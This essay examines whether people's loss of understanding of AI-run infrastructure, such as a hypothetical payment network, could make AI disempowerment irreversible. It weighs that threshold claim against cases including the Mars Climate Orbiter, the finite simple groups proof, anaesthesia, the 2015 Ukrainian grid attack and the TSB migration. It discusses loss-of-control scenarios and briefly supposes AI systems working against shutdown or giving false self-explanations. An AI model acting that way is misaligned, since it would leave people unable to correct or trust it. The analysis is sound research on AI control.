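# Loss of Human Understanding as a Point of No Return in AI Disempowerment

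## The claim and the argument behind it

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) in which people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI systems, without any machine seizing power. Most of the handovers make sense to whoever makes them, because the AI system is cheaper, faster or better at the task. One worry is that once no person understands the automated systems on which a society depends, people can no longer regain control over those systems, however much they want to. This threshold claim is much stronger than the claim that such a society would be fragile or badly run.

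In one hypothetical case, set some decades from now, AI systems run a national payment network. They wrote its software and revise it every night. They also flag transfers that look fraudulent, set how much cash each bank must keep available, and choose which faults to repair first. The engineers who ran the previous network have retired, and no one trained successors because there would have been no work for them. The network works well. Then the government orders it to stop refusing payments from one poor region. The order either changes nothing or disrupts payments elsewhere, and nobody can say why. It is unclear whether people could take back control of the network.

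They could keep issuing orders and learn from the results, train engineers from the old manuals, ask the AI systems for an explanation, or switch the network off and settle accounts on paper while they built a simpler one. The threshold claim holds only if all of these attempts fail, which depends on practical facts such as how many weeks a country can go without electronic payments and how much the manuals leave out.

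### Comprehension in the writing on gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that these systems need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that mistreats the people it needs harms itself. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens and are less accountable to them. If AI systems come to do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the security forces, the need for people disappears. Deliberate steering then becomes less effective too, because strikes put little pressure on employers who don't need the strikers.

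In this account, financial markets might move too fast for people to take part in them, and an AI-driven economy might become too complex for people to understand, so that nobody could regulate it or make an informed economic decision. In government, AI systems might make decisions too complex for people to review, and any review that did happen might "depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Citizens might need AI assistance just to find out what the law requires of them. Human skill could start to decline early, through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once firms and students expect a machine to take over a task, they stop paying to learn it, which makes the takeover more likely. All of this is conditional, and Kulveit and colleagues argue for it more from incentives than from observed cases.

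Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible". In their account, lost leverage is mostly what prevents recovery, for example when an automated security apparatus can predict unrest and shut it down before it builds. They do not name incomprehension as the threshold, and they leave the location of any tipping point as an open research question. The threshold claim is about lost knowledge, and either loss could happen without the other. A population could understand its payment network perfectly and have no means of making anyone change it, or hold all the votes and all the money and be unable to work out what change to order.

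Hardly anyone states the threshold claim outright. The closest statement of it is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, which the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted in Wired (2000). Kaczynski imagines a stage at which the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control", and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage covers incomprehension and dependence but does not consider whether people could relearn what they had forgotten. Older works contain other parts of the claim. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in 1976 that a computer becomes indispensable once it is enmeshed in a larger structure (quoted in Nicholas Carr's *Eliza's world*). Weizenbaum's student Rosenberg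 (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, linked the incomprehensibility of large systems to the need to trust them.

Recent work makes similar claims. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) holds that the loss of control becomes irreversible when society can no longer disentangle its infrastructure from AI and people "lose the skills needed to reassert command". Skill in commanding a system differs somewhat from the ability to explain it, though the two probably decline together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a 2025 paper in which Krook expects human autonomy to decline slowly until it reaches a tipping point, but there the cause is the outsourcing of decisions, not the loss of understanding. The argument for the threshold claim therefore has to be put together from several sources.

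### Understanding, control and irreversibility

Understanding a system here means being able to explain why it behaves as it does, predict what a change would do, and alter it safely. People can have some of these abilities without the others. An experienced grid operator may predict trouble on a hot afternoon without being able to explain it, and an engineer may explain yesterday's fault without being confident enough to change the code. Understanding can also be distributed across a group whose members each know a part and can put the parts together. The threshold claim is only interesting if this distributed understanding has been lost too.

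Control is the ability to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them. This definition is simple to apply to a single machine but harder to apply to humanity, which has no central authority or agreed list of objectives. Humanity's goals emerge from markets, culture and the competition of ideas. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) therefore treats control at this scale as the collective capacity "to set and reset goals" that determine the future humanity inhabits. On that definition, people can lose control through an accumulation of reasonable local delegations, and they can lose the capacity to set goals as well as the capacity to achieve them. Control in this sense depends partly on understanding. People who no longer know what the payment network could do, for example, are poorly placed to choose an attainable goal for it.

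In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI-related failures could become permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that people can keep a meaningful say over an infrastructure without watching everything it does or knowing how each part works. In their view, people need institutions through which they can set its main aims, contest particular decisions and change the terms on which AI operates.

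A loss is irreversible when those inside the situation have no realistic way to reverse it. If a country needed twenty years to train engineers and build a new payment network, and the work took a tenth of national income, its loss would be slow and costly to reverse but not permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and that anyone who claims permanence must explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed.

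Sienicki and Sienicki write *H*<sub>agency</sub>(*t*), a value between 0 and 1, for how much influence people have at time *t*. They write *Q*<sub>agency</sub> for the probability, given some hazardous process, that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, either by keeping it or by getting it back. A country under wartime emergency rule might have a low *H* and a *Q* close to 1, while a prosperous country halfway through automating everything might have a high *H* and a falling *Q*. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way of measuring either quantity, and they note that even a very low *Q* is only an estimate of risk and does not show that the irreversible loss has happened. The threshold claim is about *Q*, but much alarming evidence about AI and human skill is about *H*.

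### The point of no return

A permanent loss can begin well before anyone feels it. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, describes feedback loops in which a threat weakens its victim's ability to respond to it. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system that would fight it, and a criminal organisation that intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police weakens a city's ability to fight crime. Past a critical threshold, the victim can no longer get the threat under control, and this typically happens while the victim still has a good deal of power. A business may be past saving once too many key employees have left, even though its offices are still open.

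The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it), and coordination among the people involved. Loss of understanding damages reasoning. The authority in charge of the payment network might keep its legal powers, its budget and the cooperation of the banks, but not know what to do with them. A single spiral can also contain several thresholds. A country might lose the ability to modify its network safely long before it lost the ability to build a crude replacement, so anyone who announced a point of no return would have to say which ability had been lost.

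In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written widely on the control of AI, describes a similar early transition. It occurs when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell adds that most people he talks to think this has already happened, though that is only evidence of opinion among people he knows. He has far more capable AI in mind than the software of a payment network, but the same comparison between time left and time needed applies. The network's point of no return would come when training new engineers began to take longer than the last people able to teach them would be around.

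*Disempowerment spirals* allows that the threshold may hold only without outside intervention. A cult member who can no longer leave alone may leave with the help of relatives. A country that has forgotten how to run its payment system may hire people from a country that still knows how, but humanity as a whole has no outsiders who could help.

### Five premises

The argument for the threshold claim has five premises.

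1. Without human understanding there is no human control.
2. Where AI runs critical systems, human expertise and its institutions decay.
3. Rebuilding the understanding would need the AI systems themselves.
4. People cannot rely on understanding that they obtain in that way.
5. People cannot stop or replace the systems for long enough to do without them.

Together, the premises rule out the ways people might try to regain control of the payment network. Under premise 1, they cannot steer it by trial and error. Under premise 2, the engineers are gone, as are the schools that might have trained more, and under premise 3, manuals and ordinary tools would not make up for their absence. Premise 4 rules out learning from the AI system, and premise 5 rules out returning to paper. If all five hold, nobody inside the situation has a realistic way back, which is the account of permanence that Sienicki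 and Sienicki ask for.

Taken literally, premise 1 is too strong, because people can stop many things they do not understand. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits and precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning sign before anyone has explained the underlying problem. So premise 1 has to be about reliably redirecting a system, and premise 5 has to rule out simply shutting it down. This makes the argument more vulnerable than it looks, since a society with a workable way of living without its AI systems could get by without understanding them.

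Premise 2 is about atrophy, the decay of skills and of the institutions that train and use them. Some decay is easy to believe, but the argument requires so much that people could not start again from what remains, such as a few retired engineers, a university course, or an old machine in a museum.

Premise 3 describes a bootstrapping dependence, in which people need an automated system to understand that same system again. If people could use an older AI model, or one from a rival supplier, to examine the payment network, they would still depend on AI, but not on the system they were trying to check. The observation by Kulveit and colleagues that review may need "yet more" AI supports only this general dependence on AI. The threshold claim requires dependence on the same system, or some reason to think that all the available AI systems share the same faults.

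That reason matters for premise 4 too. The system's explanation of itself might be false without any deception, because producing a plausible explanation is a different task from producing a true one. Someone who already understood the network could check the explanation, but the argument assumes that nobody does. People can still test the predictions that an explanation usually implies. If the AI system attributes the refused payments to a particular fraud rule, engineers can suspend the rule in one town and see whether payments there go through. I suspect premise 4 depends on how much people who started with no understanding of the network could learn from a long series of such tests.

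Premise 5 holds when a society needs more time to build a substitute that people understand than it can bear to be without the system. An organisation may then have the legal authority and the physical switch to turn the system off but be unable to use them. A paper procedure that staff rehearse every year extends the outage a society can tolerate, and good records shorten the time needed to build a substitute.

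### Impossible, or only harder every year

"Point of no return" can refer to two conclusions. The strong one, the threshold claim itself, is that regaining control becomes impossible past a certain point. The weak one is that regaining control becomes slower and harder the longer people wait. The strong conclusion requires all five premises to hold completely and permanently. One surviving school of payment engineers, or one trustworthy way of checking what an AI system reports, would be enough to refute it. The weak conclusion requires the premises to hold only to a degree. If expertise declines without disappearing, and AI explanations are unreliable but not useless, each year of delay still makes regaining control slower and harder.

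The strong version is demanding because all five premises must hold, and confidence in each one separately settles very little about whether they all do. Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent. If the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent. They are plainly not independent, since the decay of expertise in premise 2 makes the reliance on AI in premise 3 more likely. Depending on how the premises are related, the chance could be as high as 80 per cent or, if they tended to exclude one another, as low as zero.

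The weak conclusion, that recovery gets harder as understanding is lost but stays possible, is still serious. A forty-year recovery would last many people's whole working lives. But the two conclusions support different policies. If there is a point of no return, almost any sacrifice is justified to avoid crossing it. If recovery only gets harder, a society can reasonably weigh the burden of maintaining expertise against the expected burden of rebuilding it later.

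### Does society just watch?

Jedlička objects to gradual scenarios in general, with Kulveit and colleagues as one of his two main targets. He credits these scenarios with bringing economics, politics and culture into a discussion that had been mostly about technology, but argues that they model society badly. They include only feedback loops in which each loss of influence produces the next, and leave out the loops that would slow the process down. People in these scenarios do not interpret what is happening to them, organise or fight back, though history suggests that they would. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, and American screenwriters won contract rules on the use of AI in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than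 weavers were.

The criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that pressure in one domain spreads to the others, so companies displacing workers would also lobby the state that might protect those workers. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Timing is also decisive for the threshold claim. Protest can keep engineers in their jobs while there are still engineers, which bears directly on premise 2. Once there are none, protesters can still force the authorities to shut down the payment network, but they cannot run one themselves.

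Jedlička's more fundamental point is about geography. Gradual scenarios tend to assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, but the European Union, the United States and China have different laws, labour markets and reasons for caution. If they automate at different speeds, a country that loses its understanding could get help from neighbours that kept theirs, whereas humanity as a whole has no outside help. Some lost techniques have come back this way. However, different laws may not be enough to stop countries from losing their understanding together. By Jedlička's own account, a small number of mostly American corporations control leading AI research. If most countries bought their payment networks from the same few suppliers, their engineers could all forget the same things at about the same time.

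## When nobody understands the whole system

An obvious objection to the threshold claim is that people already control systems that no single person fully understands. The engineers who shape a modern airliner's wings could not write its flight software, and nobody understands all of a chip factory or a large computer program either. Yet airlines fly airliners safely, manufacturers modify them, and regulators ground them when something goes wrong. If people can control such systems, then the fact that no single person understands a system cannot mean that people have lost control of it. Even before AI systems ran the payment network in the earlier example, each of its engineers probably understood only part of it.

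Software researchers have long accepted that there may be nobody who understands a whole system. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) cites case studies that Curtis and colleagues published in 1988, in which no one developer understood all of a system. Storey adds that software development has never needed such a person, only a team with enough shared understanding to change the program safely, coordinate its work and hold people accountable. She also draws on Edwin Hutchins (1995), who studied how a navy crew works out its ship's position. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks while others record them and plot them on a chart. In Hutchins's theory, thinking can belong to a whole system of people, tools and the interactions among them.

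### Knowledge that only a group has

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) made a related argument about knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence*. His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then analysed the results. One of the physicists told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and that many authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the theorists nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment.

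Hardwig reduces this to a chain of five people. A knows that *m* is true, and B knows that *n* is true. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *o* follows from *m*. D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that *p* follows from *n* and *o* together. E knows only that D knows *p*. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*, so it is unclear who, if anyone, knows it. Hardwig suggests that perhaps a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the community knows *p*, in which case D and E may say "we know that *p*" but not "I know that *p*". He thinks philosophers may find the second answer easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have the evidence for it.

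This supports the objection only up to a point, because understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge. An engineer can tell a manager that a change to the payment network is safe, and the manager then has good reason to believe it, but does not gain the engineer's ability to make the change. Similarly, if *m* turned out to be false, E would have no idea that *p* was in doubt, while C would see at once that *o* had lost its support and could warn D. The chain works only because some of its members know how the claims depend on one another.

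### Three conditions

To understand a system, then, a group must meet three conditions. It is not enough for its members to believe one another.

1. Coverage: each part of the system has someone who understands it.
2. Connection: wherever one part affects another, someone understands how.
3. Assembly: people can find those who have this knowledge and bring them together in time to use it.

In Hardwig's chain, A and B provide coverage, while C and D provide connection. Hardwig also touches on assembly when he observes that a person who cannot find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to any of them. Storey treats it as a warning sign when members of a software team lose track of who knows what. How quickly a group must assemble depends on the system. Engineers may have a few days to fix a payment network that has stopped working, but mathematicians can take years over a gap in a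 proof.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, although people on its teams understood the parts that mattered. The spacecraft steadied itself with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Spacecraft engineers at the contractor Lockheed Martin Astronautics reported the size of these pushes in a data file, which navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to calculate the orbiter's path. The file's specification required metric units (newton-seconds), but the software that produced the file used pound-seconds, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned.

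The navigators lacked information that others on the project had. The orbiter's own computer calculated the pushes correctly and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know that until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software, and seem to have assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier Mars spacecraft. Sunlight on the orbiter's lopsided solar panel kept speeding up the wheels. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but they dropped the idea without telling the navigators. The thrusters then fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected.

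The people who each understood part of the system also failed to combine what they knew. In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the files, the navigators noticed something wrong with the figures. They raised the problem by email instead of through the project's formal reporting procedure. About an hour before the orbiter was due to enter orbit, they calculated that it might pass as low as 110 kilometres above Mars. This still seemed survivable because the minimum safe height was 80 kilometres. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise it, but nobody had prepared for one. The true height was probably 57 kilometres. Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the units error was discovered two days later.

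The problem was harder than those two days suggest. Losing a spacecraft gives people a strong reason to search, and the error was hard to see beforehand because most of the thrust acted at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth, where tracking could not measure it directly. Even so, since April the two teams together had known enough to find the mistake.

### The enormous theorem

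Mathematicians have had decades to understand the classification of the finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), a history of the project in EMS Magazine, puts the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages. More than 100 mathematicians wrote it, in some 500 articles, mostly between 1950 and the early 1980s. Specialists can in principle check each paper, but the proof is "difficult or impossible to understand as a whole".

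Daniel Gorenstein was mostly responsible for the connections. In 1972 he presented a programme that divided the remaining work into cases, so that a young mathematician could take on one case without mastering the rest. He then handed out tasks and kept track of progress. Remmert and Waldecker argue that a proof like this needs at least one person with "the whole picture in mind", and that Gorenstein filled this role from the 1970s until his death in 1992. The objection therefore needs a qualification, since a large project can do without anyone who knows every detail but may still need a few people who know how everything fits together.

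Those people can be wrong about whether every part has been covered. In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, but he had been misinformed about one difficult case, the quasithin groups. A mathematician had dealt with part of that case but never published the work. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. In the two decades between, nobody could have detected the gap from the short list of groups that everyone used.

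A few specialists have also been writing a consolidated version of the proof. Gorenstein began it with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and Inna Capdeboscq later joined them. The work was only partly complete when Thomas (2015) described it in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. By 2023 the group had published ten volumes and was preparing several more. Counting the work of Aschbacher and Smith, the new proof had already reached about 5,000 pages, its planned final length. In 2011 Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also published an overview of about 350 pages, which Scientific American likened to a student's study guide.

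For now, the classification narrowly meets the three conditions. Aschbacher, Lyons and Solomon are in their late seventies or early eighties, and few younger mathematicians have worked through the whole argument. Because the specialists know one another, assembly is easy while they are alive. The new volumes record much of what only these people knew about how the cases fit together. That will help later readers learn the proof, though they will have to work through thousands of pages without being able to ask the people who wrote them.

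### When some of the links are AI systems

Human mathematicians may not have to do that work. A participant in Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for users of the proof language Lean, thought the proof of the classification was so long that it was hopeless to ask people to formalise it, which means rewriting it as code that a computer can check line by line. The participant suggested making this a standard challenge for AI.

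AI systems have since formalised mathematics on a very large scale. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic's AI system turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that the start-up Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines. The company has also published a report on formalising the classification itself.

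Suppose that the classification has a complete computer-checked proof and that the last human experts on it have died. Some people would say that mathematicians as a group still understand the theorem well enough. Most of them already rely on results they have never checked, just as C relies on A, and a computer that has verified every line may be a better authority than a colleague's memory. It would also have rejected a proof with the quasithin case missing. Sometimes no colleague is able to check a proof. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the formalisation community to check one of his in 2020 because nobody else knew the field well enough, and six months later he learned that it was correct. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London quoted by TechRadar, thinks that the products of AI formalisation are now "robust enough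 to be built upon".

Others would say that the group now holds only an answer. Hardwig insists that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence, and here it would end with a file that no person has read in full. Mathematicians would know that there are exactly 26 exceptions but could not explain why. Storey similarly complains that when software teams let AI write their documentation, this "substitutes the appearance of understanding for the real thing" and makes the loss harder to detect. Hardwig also points out that peers usually catch biased or dishonest experts, since only peers can test their arguments. If no person shares an AI system's expertise, it has no human peers, and everyone is in the position of a layperson.

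Both sides are partly right, because understanding as defined here includes several abilities. With a checked proof, mathematicians could change a definition and see which steps failed, so they would keep some ability to predict the effects of a change and to make it safely. They would lose most of the ability to explain the result, but could accept that loss because a Lean proof can be checked without trusting the AI system that wrote it. However, Mehta notes that computer checks can go wrong, and verifying a proof does not show that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

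A payment network is much harder to check, because nobody has a complete statement of what it should do. The Mars Climate Orbiter illustrates the difference. Automatically comparing the data file with its specification could have caught the wrong units, even if nobody involved understood navigation. But it would not have revealed to the navigators that the engineers had dropped the daily flip, since the file could have been correct without the flip. AI systems therefore threaten a group's understanding less when they look after single parts and people test the output than when they alone know how the parts affect one another.

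### The threshold restated

The objection defeats the threshold claim as first stated, since people control many systems that no one person understands. It does not defeat a version about groups, in which people cannot regain control of a critical system once they have lost so much coverage, connection or ability to assemble that those who remain cannot restore what is missing. Evidence about individuals, such as whether any one person understands the whole payment network or whether one engineer still understands its fraud rules, would do little to support or refute this version.

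The restated threshold is a matter of degree. Storey asks only for "sufficient" shared understanding, and most real teams probably have some parts that nobody understands well. Coverage can also become thin long before any part loses its last expert. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with two experts who understand no other part. Each expert has a one in ten chance of leaving within a year, and nobody who leaves is replaced. If they leave independently, the chance that every part still has an expert after a year is (1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. With three experts for each part, it is (1 − 0.1<sup>3</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or about 90 per cent. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because people who trained together tend to retire at about the same time, as the leading experts on the classification have begun to do.

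Losing the last expert on one part is not yet the threshold either. The quasithin case had no complete proof for about twenty years after Gorenstein's announcement, but Aschbacher and Smith knew the surrounding theory well enough to work one out. A payment network that lost its only expert on fraud rules could recover in the same way if engineers who understood the neighbouring parts had enough time to study the rules. The work would take longer with each of those engineers who left, and eventually nobody would be able to do it.

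## Controlling a system without understanding it

Suppose the last engineers who could have worked out the payment network's fraud rules have retired, and nobody left can rebuild what they knew. Even then, people have lost control of the network for good only if control requires understanding (Premise 1) and they cannot stop or replace the network for long enough to do without it (Premise 5).

### What control requires

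*Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four requirements for control. The first, the ability to set and change goals, is already part of the definition of control. The second is a working control loop, in which people or their equipment sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and sense again to see what changed. The third is enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the system. A heating system lacks that capacity in a blizzard if its boiler is weak, or if it has a powerful boiler but reads the temperature only once a year. The fourth is that the parts of the system pursue goals that fit well enough with the overall goal.

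Understanding is not among the four, although it helps with all of them. Under the paper's definition, a goal that would come about without any action does not count, which is why nobody controls the sunrise. People who are content with a payment network that happens to do what they want are therefore not in control of it unless they could also get something different from it.

Control also comes in levels, so people can lose control of one goal and keep control of a higher one. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. The government in the payment example cannot make the network accept payments from the poor region, but it may still be able to make sure that people there can buy and sell, by sending cash or licensing a second network. Conversely, engineers might be able to adjust every fraud rule and still be unable to reduce fraud. Anyone who says that people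 have lost control should therefore say which people, and over which goal.

### Having enough responses

The capacity requirement comes from W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956), which holds that a regulator can keep outcomes steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

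Having few possible responses limits an operator's control, even if the operator always chooses the best one. Suppose a network can suffer 12 kinds of fault, the operator has three responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each fault. A given outcome can then arise from at most three faults, one for each response, so the 12 faults lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, whatever the operator chooses. Holding the outcome constant would take at least 12 responses. Real systems are often easier to control because one response can fix many unrelated faults, as restarting a computer does.

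Someone who can only leave the payment network running or turn it off has two possible responses, which may be enough to stop a disaster but not to get one region's payments accepted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also distinguishes the variety of responses a system has from the variety it will actually use. A heating system whose settings never allow full power has less usable capacity than its boiler could provide. Similarly, an off switch adds no usable variety if no minister would dare to press it.

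Ashby's law concerns the responses available to a controller, and people can find these by trial and error without being able to explain why they work. In practice, however, people who don't understand a system have fewer responses to use, because an engineer who cannot predict what a change will do usually leaves the setting alone.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant proved a theorem that looks like much better support for premise 1. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they argued that regulating a system well requires a model of it. If people must have a model of the payment network to control it, and having a model means understanding, premise 1 follows.

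The theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that can respond in various ways, and an outcome that depends on both. If the system is a room, the states might be cold, mild and hot, and the responses might be heating, doing nothing and cooling. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

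The proof starts from a regulator that already keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible. Suppose that, when the room is cold, it sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing, and that the two responses lead to different outcomes. If it shifted slightly towards the response whose outcome is more common overall, the entropy would fall, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. So in any given state, every response that the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them without losing anything. The simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so its behaviour is a mapping from the system's states to its own actions.

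"Model" here means only that mapping. A card with the instructions "heat when cold, do nothing when mild, cool when hot" is a model of the room in this sense, and so is a thermostat, which understands nothing. Conant and Ashby add that nobody has to build the model deliberately, since it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", as an operator's rules of thumb do.

The theorem therefore gives premise 1 little support. It doesn't specify who or what holds the mapping, and in the payment example the AI systems would hold it. It also covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, while a government might need only an adequate one. Conant and Ashby note that a needlessly complicated regulator can do just as well without being a model. A steady outcome also isn't necessarily a good one. A payment network that refused every payment would have zero entropy, so somebody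 still has to decide which steady outcome is worth having.

The theorem establishes that a regulator loses something if it responds identically to states that need different responses. People who intervene in the network themselves must be able to tell those states apart and know what to do in each, which takes much less than an explanation of how the network works. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the theorem for a stronger conclusion, that whoever makes the decisions needs a model good enough to determine the effects of an intervention, now and in the future. This is sensible advice, but the mapping in the theorem contains no forecast.

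### Judging a system by its results

General anaesthesia is a well-known example of control without explanation. Surgeons have used it since the 1840s, but scientists still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Anaesthetists nevertheless control unconsciousness closely by adjusting the dose as a patient's breathing, heart rate and blood pressure change. The standard measure of an inhaled drug's strength is the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon makes a cut. Researchers obtained these values by observing patients, without a theory of unconsciousness.

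Anaesthetists have two of the three abilities that make up understanding, prediction and safe alteration, but they cannot fully explain how anaesthetics work. They can predict what a larger dose will do, they know which patients it endangers, and they can correct a fall in blood pressure with other drugs. The case refutes premise 1 if understanding requires a full explanation, but not if it requires only some ability to predict.

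Several conditions make this kind of control possible. Trouble usually shows within minutes, while there is still time to act. The anaesthetist measures the patient's condition directly and does not rely on the drug to report it. Changing the dose has much the same effect today as it had last year, and doctors have learned from an enormous number of patients.

Some goals for the payment network meet these conditions. Shopkeepers know at once when the network refuses a payment, and a government can count complaints by region without help from the AI systems. The network's rule for how much cash each bank must keep available is different, because a reserve that is too small looks the same as a sufficient one until depositors panic. That might happen once in a generation, and by then it is too late to learn from the result. People can thus control a system by its results when failures appear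 early, do little damage, and show up in measurements that do not come from the system. Where failures are rare and disastrous, people need to predict them, and premise 1 is much closer to the truth.

### Switching off and working by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to part of Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) gives the fullest public account. The attackers had been inside the networks of three regional distribution companies for more than six months, and they struck all three within half an hour of one another. They locked operators out of their workstations and opened circuit breakers remotely, taking at least 27 substations offline and leaving about 225,000 customers without power.

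The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery by wiping computers and corrupting the devices that carried commands to the substations. Even operators who got their workstations back could not close the breakers remotely. The companies sent field staff, who operated the equipment manually and restored power in less than four hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2016), summarising an EnergyWire report, gives six hours and says the crews could do this because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet period.

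The attack served as an unplanned test of switching a system off. E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and most of the country's consumers kept their electricity. They recommend judging any outage by its scale and by the time to full restoration. Both measures matter for premise 5, because a society can switch off a system it does not understand if it can bear the scale and length of the resulting outage, and if the switch works independently of the system. Ukrainian operators could not rely on their screens that afternoon. The US government alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, issued by CISA, advises companies to assume in their plans that the control system "is actively working counter to" safe operation. The same assumption makes sense for anyone who intends to turn off an AI system.

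Working by hand depended on the old controls and on crews who knew how the substations worked. The attack had taken away the crews' remote control and their view of the grid, but not that knowledge. It was also confined to regional distribution, so the crews were reconnecting customers to a grid that was still running, which is much easier than restarting one that has shut down. Even so, CISA reported that two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints.

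A payment network has no breakers to close by hand, but people can settle a limited number of accounts on paper. Suppose the network handles 20 million payments a day and a trained clerk can process 400. Replacing it would take 50,000 clerks. If the government limited the paper system to wages, pensions and deliveries to food shops, and these made up one payment in twenty, it would need 2,500. People may be able to keep the essential part of a service going by hand even when they can't run all of it. To do so, they need physical equipment or paperwork they can work with, enough people who know how (regular drills help), and agreement on what to leave undone.

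### Replacing the system

Replacing a system avoids the limits of manual work, but it can go badly even when the old system works and its engineers are available. TSB, a British bank, kept its accounts on Lloyds Banking Group's systems until April 2018, when it moved them to Proteo4UK, a new platform from its Spanish owner, Sabadell. Computer Weekly reported that customers were locked out of their accounts, some saw money disappear, and others could see strangers' accounts. Lunn (2019) reports in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* that up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks. This planned replacement affected more than eight times as many customers as the sabotage of three power companies, although losing online banking is less serious than losing electricity in December.

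The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for the bank, and ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019) summarises its findings. TSB had moved five million customer records at once onto a platform that was not ready. More than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people had helped to build the platform. According to Credit Strategy, the review described the system as "neither stable nor complete". Lunn estimates the cost at £330 million and Tech Monitor at £366 million.

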